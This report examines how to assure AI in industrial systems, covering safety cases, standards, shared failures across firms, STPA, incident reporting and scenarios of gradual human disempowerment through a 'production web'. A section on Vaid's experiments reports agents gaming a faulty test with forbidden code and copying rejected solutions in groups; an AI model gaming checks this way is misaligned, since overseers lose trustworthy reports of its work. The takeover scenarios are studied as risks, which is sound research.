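A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for the machine-learning part of a safety case. At each of its six stages, the team writes down a claim, the evidence for it and why that evidence is enough. The examples in the table apply the stages to the camera that stops a robot.

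| Stage | What the team has to show for the camera |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the camera must contribute to keeping people safe, and where |
| Safety requirements | How reliably and how quickly it must detect a person for the robot to stop in time |
| Data | That the images include kneeling workers, poor light and people carrying boxes |
| Learning | That the choice of model and training method suits the requirements |
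| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on images the developers did not use for training |
| Deployment | That it still works with the real camera, computer and robot, and that somebody monitors it |

AMLAS is strong because it starts from the hazard. A model that finds 99% of people in a standard collection of photographs may find far fewer in a dusty warehouse, and anyone using AMLAS has to check whether it does. The method was designed mainly for models that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples, so it does not directly fit a valve controller that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Calum Imrie and colleagues proposed a version for such systems in 2025.

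A safety case can be well organised and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Machine learning leaves even more room for such mistakes, since no rule determines when a set of images is complete enough. An independent reviewer who looks for missing hazards can help. AMLAS has worked examples, but so far there is little evidence that plants using it have fewer accidents.

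### What the standards allow

TR 5469 combines two criteria: how well engineers can assure a technology and how closely it is connected to a safety function. It defines three classes for the first criterion.

| Class | Can engineers assure it? | Position in a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional-safety standards | Existing standards apply |
| II | Yes, with existing standards and additional methods | Additional requirements apply |
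| III | No known methods are sufficient | No suitable set of requirements exists |

The second scale runs from level A, for AI inside a working safety system, to level D, for AI separated well enough that it cannot affect one. Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop the system, such as a language model that writes control code. Level C covers AI with an indirect influence, including the optimiser that put more demands on the tank's safety function. Engineers can use AI of any class at level D, but class III AI has no accepted route to approval at the other levels. Many industrial controllers probably belong at level C, so their owners cannot assume that a separate emergency shutdown is enough for the AI to be approved.

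The scheme leaves a lot to judgement. A supplier and an assessor could disagree about whether the extra tests for a neural network are sufficient, which determines whether the network belongs in class II or III. TR 5469 is only guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development and will contain requirements. Its scope will be the same, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the German adoption of Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3, a collection of examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

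The delay affects IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I software, but includes class II software only in combination with TS 22440. Voting on the first part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's entry for the same standard, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 is not finished by then, the new general standard will refer engineers to unfinished requirements for most learned components.

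### Language models and the case for wider use

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advised in December 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Models have improved considerably since then, which weakens an argument based only on how often they make mistakes.

A plant would still need 30,000 representative tests without an error to show that a language model makes the wrong safety decision less than once in 10,000 times. The model can also give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. If the supplier updates the model, the plant may have to repeat much of the testing. The advice is therefore still right for decisions such as whether to shut down a reactor, but it need not rule out using a language model to suggest hazards to a HAZOP team or to write code that others verify.

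There is a serious case for using other kinds of AI more widely, since refusing a better controller also has drawbacks. In the live tests in two commercial buildings, reinforcement learning used less energy than the existing controller, and a bad decision there would normally only make an office uncomfortable.

AI control might also make a plant safer by keeping it further from its limits. Overflows are too rare to test this, but the company can count high-level alarms instead. Suppose a tank had 12 of these alarms in the year before AI took over and four in the year after. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of a split at least that favourable would be only about 4%. That would be reasonable evidence of steadier control, assuming that production and the alarm settings stayed the same. It would not show how the AI behaves in a rare emergency, so the company should keep the separate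 safety function.

Using AI as part of the protection is easiest to justify where no conventional device can do the job. If nothing else can detect a worker lying behind a pallet, a camera that misses one person in 50 could prevent most of these accidents, and about 150 representative tests without a miss would support that figure. The benefit lasts only while the camera supplements other safeguards. If the company removes a fence because the camera seems to work, the worker's safety depends on a detector that fails far more often than a fence.

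## Assuring a system that spans several firms

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses a case from the coast of Washington state to show that a system can fail even when none of its parts has failed. A rental-car company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device did what its designers intended, and neither the rental company nor the ferry operator would have found the problem by testing its own equipment more thoroughly.

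Engineers usually assess a system by dividing it into parts, analysing each one and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them and interact in ways that engineers can check one pair of parts at a time. Checking pairs may not be enough. On the invented feeder, any two of the five schedulers bring the load to only 70 MW, but all five together overload the line.

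### Safeguards that fail together

Firms often rely on each other's checks. Suppose a chemical supplier's AI tests every batch for contamination before shipping, and the customer's AI tests it again on arrival. Each misses one contaminated batch in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems will miss only one contaminated batch in a million.

Now suppose both firms bought their models from one vendor, and a tenth of each system's misses come from a weakness that the models share. If p is the probability that one check fails and β is the shared fraction of failures, the probability that both fail is

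βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. About one contaminated batch in 10,000 therefore gets past both checks, a hundred times as many as if the checks failed independently.

| Number of checks | All miss the batch, if failures are independent | All miss the batch, if a tenth of failures are shared |
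|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A third check with the same weakness adds almost nothing. If the firms used more varied models and cut β to 1%, both checks would miss about one contaminated batch in 91,000. Making each model ten times more accurate would help about as much.

Buying from different vendors does not guarantee a low β. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI models from different companies may also share training data or a base model.

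Neither firm can find β by testing its own system. Three thousand tests without a failure at each firm would support the figure of 1 in 1,000 for each check, but showing directly that both fail together less than once in a million would take three million such joint tests. Looking for shared dependencies is more practical. Thapa and colleagues list the places to look, including training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. A vendor may refuse to say whose model it uses, so the customer needs to settle this before signing a contract.

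A failure can also disable the safeguard meant to deal with it. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery malfunction in 2013 that cut the power to the system meant to clear the smoke. AI in infrastructure could have a similar weakness. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI helps to manage the power grid but also needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. A grid company that planned to restore power with an AI hosted in a distant data centre could lose the AI in the same blackout.

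### Agents tested alone and in groups

AI agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy that test, but they could submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

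When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed that a teammate's forbidden solution had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

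Rejecting the forbidden solutions did not reliably stop other agents from breaking the rule. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 such solutions, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still broke the rule. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share to 12% after several rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

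These percentages do not apply to factories. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first violation in most experiments. Results also varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted violation, and on a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But the experiments show that testing an agent alone can greatly underestimate how often it breaks a rule in a group. A freight company could test for this by putting its booking agent among others that get better slots by entering false arrival times.

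### A hazard analysis across two firms

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that could cause harm, even when nothing is broken. In an invented example, a pipeline company pumps fuel into a tank at another firm's terminal, and the level rises by one percentage point a minute. The terminal's AI asks the pipeline company to stop the pump when the tank is nearly full, and the pipeline company's AI schedules the stop. If the level reaches 98%, a separate safety function closes the tank's inlet valve.

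1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The firms want to prevent injuries and spills. One hazard is too much pressure in the pipe, so the corresponding constraint is that the pressure must stay below the pipe's limit.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who sends commands and who receives feedback. The terminal can request a stop, but only the pipeline company can stop the pump, and the terminal receives no confirmation.
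3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, asks whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, if someone gives it, if its timing or order is wrong, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. Here, the unsafe action is a stop request that comes too late. The valve then closes while the pump is running, and the pressure could burst the pipe.
4. **Work out how it could happen.** The terminal's designers know that the pump takes four minutes to stop, so their AI sends its request at 93%. But the pipeline company's AI checks for requests only every five minutes. In the worst case, the pump needs nine minutes to stop, and the valve closes after five.

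The new constraint is that the terminal must send its request at least nine minutes before the tank reaches 98%, which means at 89% or lower. Both AIs, the valve and the pump had worked as specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that losses can arise this way in systems that contain AI.

The firms could also solve the problem by having the pipeline company's AI check for requests every minute, which would let the terminal wait until 93% again. They would need to negotiate, because the pipeline company would pay for the change and the terminal would gain the storage. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary of the analysis around the parts that the designers can at least partly control. No designer controls both sides when the firms are independent, so a large customer, an insurer or a regulator may have to bring them together.

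According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and the evidence cited in their handbook is mainly workshop presentations. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied the method to an advanced AI system and identified factors that an earlier outline of a safety case had not made explicit. This is useful evidence that STPA identifies more hazards in an analysis, but it does not show that plants using it have fewer accidents.

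### Safety cases that depend on another firm

The nine-minute rule is safe only while the pipeline company's AI checks for requests every five minutes. If an update changed the interval to ten minutes, the terminal would have to send its request at 84%. The terminal's safety case should therefore state the assumption that the pump stops within nine minutes. The pipeline company's safety case should contain the same figure as a commitment, with evidence for it and a duty to warn the terminal before the figure changes. The terminal would not need to see the scheduling software, which the pipeline company may want to keep secret.

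The car industry already does something similar under its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262. A supplier can develop a part without knowing which car it will go into, as long as it writes down its assumptions about the car, which the carmaker must then check. An unchecked assumption can be disastrous. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

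Each firm would own and pay for its part of the safety argument, but AI makes the firms' commitments harder to keep. A vendor can promise a maximum response time more easily than it can promise that a retrained model will behave like the old one. No one seems to have published a trial of linked safety cases for AI systems at independent companies.

A firm also cannot make reliable commitments if it does not know where its staff use AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. Interviewees at all but one organisation described unapproved AI use as common. Staff mostly used chatbots to draft documents, find information and help with code, and some had uploaded engineering drawings. No interviewee reported unapproved AI agents, safety-critical use or a major incident,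 but managers may not see all AI use, especially on personal phones.

The researchers call the result "assurance erosion", because an organisation's official records may no longer match how people work. Sometimes the organisation had approved the software, but the vendor later switched on AI features that nobody had assessed. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked public AI tools early. Others worried that blocking would push staff onto their own devices, and many offered an approved tool instead, which reduced unapproved use but did not eliminate it. Such use could still affect a partner firm. In the pipeline example, an engineer could ask a chatbot to summarise the stopping procedure, and the summary could omit the five-minute checking interval.

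### Joint simulation and stress tests

In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests to make sure the failure of one component does not cascade through the infrastructure that AI depends on. For the pipeline, the two firms could connect simulators of their equipment, run both real AI systems on them, and delay messages or add a false level reading. The systems would fail the test if the simulated pressure exceeded the pipe's limit.

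Thapa and colleagues suggest another measure, the time between detecting a problem and containing it. If the terminal detects the problem when the tank is 93% full, the firms have five minutes to stop the flow before the valve closes, but they may need nine. A joint test could reveal this gap even if nobody had thought to look for it. However, the paper proposes a research agenda and does not test its criteria at a plant.

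Technical standards can partly solve the confidentiality problem. The Functional Mock-up Interface lets a firm export a simulation as a compiled file, which a partner can run without seeing the source code. An AI agent that runs on a vendor's cloud can't be packaged in such a file, so the vendor would have to give the testers access to the same version.

Frequent updates are harder to deal with. If five firms each update their AI once a month, the combination changes every six days on average. The firms would need to automate the tests or agree which changes require a new test. On a power grid, the grid company could run the tests and recover the cost through connection charges. NERC already organises GridEx, an exercise held every two years in which power companies practise responding to attacks, but GridEx mainly tests people and procedures. A supply chain has no equivalent organiser.

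### Logs that identify each AI

If an AI purchasing agent uses a clerk's account, the log will show that the clerk placed the order. CISA's joint guidance of December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, therefore advises operating companies to log each AI under an identity clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. It also tells them to list their AI components and any other components that depend on those.

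Tracing a decision across firms would require each message to carry more information, such as the model version, the firm responsible for it, an accurate timestamp and a reference to the input it relied on. An investigator could then follow the distributor's order for 900 cases back to the orders and forecasts that led to it.

The firms would not have to show each other everything. Each could keep its own log and regularly send a neutral party a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that would no longer match if anyone edited the log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about prices or recipes, but the neutral party could later use it to confirm that the log was unchanged. The firms could share the small cost. A contract or a court order would still have to require them to hand over the logs after an accident.

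Vaid found that many agents copied forbidden solutions from a shared record even when it marked them as rejected. This suggests that agents should not have open access to a log that firms keep for investigators.

### Circuit breakers for orders and loads

A circuit breaker pauses automated activity when that activity crosses a preset limit. For a purchasing agent, it could hold an unusually large order until a person confirms it. Suppose a wholesaler's orders for a product are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 20. A limit of 160 cases would hold about one ordinary order in 740. If the wholesaler orders 1,000 such products a week, a person would check one or two false alarms a week. But in a real shortage, hundreds of orders might exceed their limits in the same week.

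Experience in stock markets shows that the details of a limit matter. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a share index fell by 7%. The rule closed the markets twice in its first four trading days, and regulators suspended it, partly because investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Buyers who expect a limit on orders might similarly order early and create the surge that the limit was meant to prevent.

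Cutting off an electrical load can itself cause trouble, as the disconnections in Virginia did. If many AI schedulers respond to one price signal, limiting how fast their combined load can change would be safer. With a limit of 50 MW a minute, 1,500 MW would take 30 minutes to switch on, which would give generators time to respond.

A stock exchange sees every trade on its market, and a grid company can measure the load on a feeder and put limits into its customers' contracts. Nobody sees all the orders in a typical supply chain, so each firm can usually limit only its own agent. Competition law may also prevent rival firms from agreeing to cap their purchases or telling each other their planned prices and volumes. A buyer and its supplier generally have more freedom to discuss quantities, and a neutral body could warn of a surge by publishing only totals.

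### Reporting and investigating incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents. They were the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks organisations to keep evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. (NIST has been adopting the term "super intelligence", or SI, since a presidential order in September 2026, so it often means what earlier documents called AI.)

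The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but companies that use such agents may apply them too. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's rules or controls. This definition would leave out many of the failures described so far. The five schedulers on the feeder followed their instructions, and the false purity reading involved no agent.

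NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The future work it lists includes sharing incident information, collecting evidence and clarifying who among developers, deployers and users is responsible.

Aviation has a more developed reporting system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems and removed identifying details, with funding from the aviation regulator. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A similar scheme for industrial AI might reveal near misses that firms now keep private. Competition law need not prevent firms from sharing these reports. In 2014, US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The same reasoning could apply to reports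 of AI failures if the reports leave out prices and production plans.

After a serious accident, an investigator must be able to obtain evidence from every firm involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is funded by taxpayers and can demand records. The companies involved provide technical experts, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB investigates pipeline accidents, so it could examine the burst fuel pipe, but not a large swing in orders between a retailer and a factory.

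The United States tried a similar approach for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, founded in 2022, examined several major incidents but could not force companies to provide evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. An investigator for industrial AI would need stronger powers and more secure funding.

### What governments ask of each party

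In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that divided voluntary tasks among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure companies, civil society and public bodies. For example, it asked developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and infrastructure companies to monitor how AI performed and share the results with developers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had created the board behind the framework.

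The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is more specific to industrial equipment.

| Party | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Operating company | Agree on roles with the AI maker, equipment vendor and integrator; test AI away from the live plant first; put disclosure and data use into contracts |
| Equipment vendor | Explain which AI features a product contains; warn customers of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately; let the customer decide when to disable certain AI features |
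| Cloud provider | Document its security duties for AI |

The right to disable AI features would help when vendors switch them on before anyone has assessed them, a problem that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found. Agreeing on roles beforehand should also save time in an emergency. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a vendor's AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation on a power grid. Other tools reuse the bad information, and the response is delayed because it is unclear what the vendor and the grid company are each responsible for.

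But the guidance is voluntary, and it is written for operating companies, which must persuade their vendors to agree. A small water company may not have the bargaining power to do that. The guidance also deals mostly with a company and its direct suppliers. It would help the terminal to question the vendor of its own AI, but it gives the terminal no way to make the pipeline company reveal how often that company's AI checks for requests.

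NIST is working on guidance that could cover more of the supply chain. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile, which adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help infrastructure companies choose safety practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. The note also mentions bills of materials for AI, which list a system's components and could help firms find shared models. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026.

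Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is spreading through US infrastructure faster than people are learning to manage its risks, and that changes will become much more expensive once companies depend on it. For example, before an operating company buys a control system, it can ask for a contract that includes shared logs, notice of updates and a right to disable the AI. If it waits until the system is running the plant, the vendor can charge more for these terms or refuse them.

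## Automated industry that no one directs

A company that depends on its AI can still replace it, though not easily. Some researchers worry that whole industries could become impossible to redirect, even if no AI rebels and nobody intends that outcome. Such industries do not exist yet, so much of the argument rests on predictions about competition, ownership and law.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the harm AI could do to whole societies by who causes it and whether they mean to. Its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from AI that many parties create or use, so that no one in particular is accountable for the result. The paper cites the 2010 flash crash as a real case. It also tells a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that can operate without any people, to show how far such harm could go.

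In the story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and a later version does engineering too. Companies that keep people in central roles cannot match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. At first most people live better, because goods are cheap and many who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then trade mainly with one another, until together they can supply everything they need. Auditors cannot follow the companies' records, and even the directors cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them satisfied. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for basic needs, and the companies are using up the farmland and drinking water.

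Critch had told three versions of this story in an earlier essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors are involved and none is in overall control. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports until some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. All three end in human extinction. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI would not stop the process, because competition would push another company into its place. The three versions illustrate that the order of events may not matter if competition is strong enough, but they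 are not evidence that competition will be that strong.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to culture and government. They think economies serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example through purchases and strikes, and because companies need human workers. The need for workers is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce.

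Critch and Russell's analysis of their story comes down to four premises:

1. Automation benefits each company that adopts it.
2. Competition rewards companies that act quickly and deal with other automated companies.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. Once automated companies can supply one another, they no longer have a reason to serve human needs.

An ordinary accident, such as a tank overflowing, can result from one bad controller at a company with no competitors. A production web could form without any accidents, even if every emergency shutdown worked. It could also form without a responsibility gap inside any company, since each could have a manager who answers for its decisions while nobody could change the direction of the whole industry. Someone who finds the production web far-fetched therefore has just as much reason to give a tank an independent level sensor.

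### Reasons to keep people

Companies often gain from automation, as the steam savings at Yokkaichi suggest. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. However, the gains vary by task, and neither the newest ordering agents nor the heating controller in Darmstadt's live run beat simpler rules. These results support automating some jobs, but the production web requires much more automation than that.

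Companies may also keep human workers for quality or liability reasons. A customer might pay more for a pressure vessel that an engineer has inspected, and an insurer might refuse to cover a plant with no trained staff.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accepts that liability will matter, and predicts that investors will value companies mainly for their ability to absorb rare, very large losses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) But the paper expects the staff who check AI's work to become too few and overstretched. Checkers gain their experience by doing routine work, so a company that automates its junior jobs stops training future checkers. The paper calls the possible result a "Hollow Economy", with a great deal of activity and little human control, although it suggests that practice on AI-generated cases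 could train new experts faster.

Keeping people on for liability reasons helps only if they have the time and skill to change what the AI does, as is also true of control-room operators. If courts and insurers asked how long each inspection took, companies would have more reason to employ enough engineers.

### How much speed is worth

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides some evidence that automated markets reward speed. In this simulation, AI assistants chose among offers from competing businesses. The first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so one whose staff replied the next morning would rarely have won a sale. Even in the test with the most varied choices, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3% of the time.

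But this was a weakness of particular models from 2025 or earlier, and a buyer could fix it by making its agent wait for three offers. The result also does not show that automated companies prefer one another for any reason other than speed.

Slow physical work also limits the value of faster decisions. Suppose a steel order takes three days to negotiate and 30 days to produce and deliver. Automating the negotiation cuts the total from 33 days to about 30, or 9%, and a supplier with steel in stock could easily beat that. If robots and driverless trucks later cut production and delivery to three days, automating the negotiation would halve the total from six days to three. Companies are therefore under less pressure to automate decisions while physical work is slow, but the pressure will grow as that work gets faster.

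In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws, labour protections and political systems differ. This matters for a production web, which needs every essential industry to be automated. If the other companies still depended on one mine with human workers, those workers could stop the whole network by striking.

### Whether people would slow it down

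Regulators have restrained harmful industries before. Critch and Russell cite lead in food. Small amounts in each meal can gradually damage people's mental health without anyone noticing, so the United States relies on testing and record-keeping instead of leaving the matter to consumers. But they also cite oil and tobacco producers, who obstructed regulation for years, and they fear that an AI industry could do the same faster.

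Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat the public as passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, but argues that such conflicts can still change how a technology develops.

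International competition is a harder problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which a country tries to regulate automated companies and loses its industries to countries that offer them tax breaks. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight and limits on AI's autonomy as stopgaps, because companies will look for ways around them and countries that refuse to adopt them may grow richer.

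A refinery is hard to move, and a government can regulate goods sold in its territory wherever they were made. The EU already makes importers liable for defective products from abroad. That gives regulators power over any company that needs European customers. They would lose this power over a network that needed no human customers, so they would have to act before the network became self-sufficient.

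*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, is more hopeful about timing. It argues that relatively few people would have to agree, because few countries and companies lead in AI, and that a gradual problem gives them time to understand it. In Critch and Russell's story, by contrast, gradual change makes it hard to see when to act. The data-centre disconnections in Virginia slightly support both views, because NERC's warning did not prevent a larger event, but regulators had ordered mandatory standards by the time it happened. This is evidence that people respond late, whereas a production web requires them to keep failing until it is too late.

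### Owners, customers and courts

Even a fully automated company has owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI replaces workers but earns no wages, the income will go to the companies' human owners. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax that income. An owner who learned that their company was draining a city's reservoir could order it to stop, and a court could enforce the order. The essay accepts that a few owners might end up with nearly all the power, but that is a different problem from industry that no human controls.

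Customers could also keep automated companies useful to people. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes an economy in which nobody works but people still buy things. Its goal is to maximise

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

where x is the amount of each product that reaches consumers and p is the price they pay. Products that only companies use count for nothing in this sum. McAllester uses a result from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show how separate companies can still pursue the goal. No small change in production would improve the outcome if, and only if, there is a set of internal prices at which every active process breaks even and no inactive one would make a profit.

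For example, if a machine makes ten chairs that sell for $50 each, then wears out, and there are no other costs, its internal price is $500. If people stop buying chairs and the machine has no other use, its price falls to zero. Machines that only make more machines are worthless in this economy unless the chain eventually produces something consumers buy. Full automation therefore does not by itself cut industry off from human needs.

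But the model assumes that companies pursue this goal and that people have money to spend. McAllester suggests that purchases would reflect people's needs better if everyone received the same basic income, and also warns that the system might drift from its goal as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues see a further risk in relying on government payments, because a government that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens.

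People could also become richer while losing influence. Suppose two equally large groups of automated companies earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second pays a fifth of its earnings to its owners, who spend the money. After 50 years, the second group is 47 times its original size, but its share of the combined total has fallen from 50% to 29%. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", people would struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy.

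The first group's owners could still demand payments at any time, so they have not lost control merely by reinvesting. They would lose it only if they could no longer give effective orders. A board might let its software act without consulting it because rivals had done so, and after some years the board might no longer understand the business well enough to intervene. Outsiders could go to court, but Critch expects cheap goods to make harm difficult to prove under competition law that focuses on consumers.

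Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that everyone losing power to AI that does what its users want is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Both figures are personal judgements, and no existing industry is similar enough to a production web to test them.

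### How much trade already runs without approval

Current data mainly cover how far companies have adopted automation and how much speed helps them. Adoption has gone furthest in purchasing, where AI agents at several large companies already agree to binding terms. People still set the agents' limits, however, and many of the suppliers they negotiate with may also be represented by people. Counts of autonomous negotiations, such as Pactum's for Honeywell, do not show how often software represented both buyer and seller, as a production web would require.

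*Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign* (Gibson, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that 63% of senior procurement leaders expect AI to improve performance significantly within three years, but only 25% have redesigned jobs because of it. A company can automate approvals without redesigning jobs, so the 25% figure does not measure how many purchases go through without human involvement.

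Logistics is similar. Daws (2026) reports in *Supply chains detect fast, act slow* that most spending on disruptions still goes toward detecting them faster rather than acting on them faster. Gieger and Metzger write that most supply chains still depend on people to interpret results and pass decisions between disconnected systems. Metzger works for SAP, which sells AI for supply chains and has little reason to understate how much AI is used.

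Unattended production is older than modern AI. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since the early 2000s, with nobody on the factory floor for long periods. People still design those robots, maintain the factory and decide what to order. At Yokkaichi, the AI controls part of one distillation column while operators supervise it. The automation at neither site is close to running a whole company, let alone a network of companies.

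According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a study of cause and effect would need comparable records from many companies of the tasks they delegate to AI, the cost of its errors and how often people override it. The paper relies instead on broader indicators, such as investment in AI and the number of industrial robots, which do not show whether a factory's manager approves every production schedule or nobody does.

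Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. To detect a production web, researchers would also need to know how much trade happens without human approval on either side, and how much of the output reaches people. If automated trade grew but nearly all of its output still ended up in homes, hospitals and shops, the economy would resemble McAllester's. If the share going only into more machines grew year after year, that could be an early sign of a production web, although an ordinary investment boom would look the same at first.
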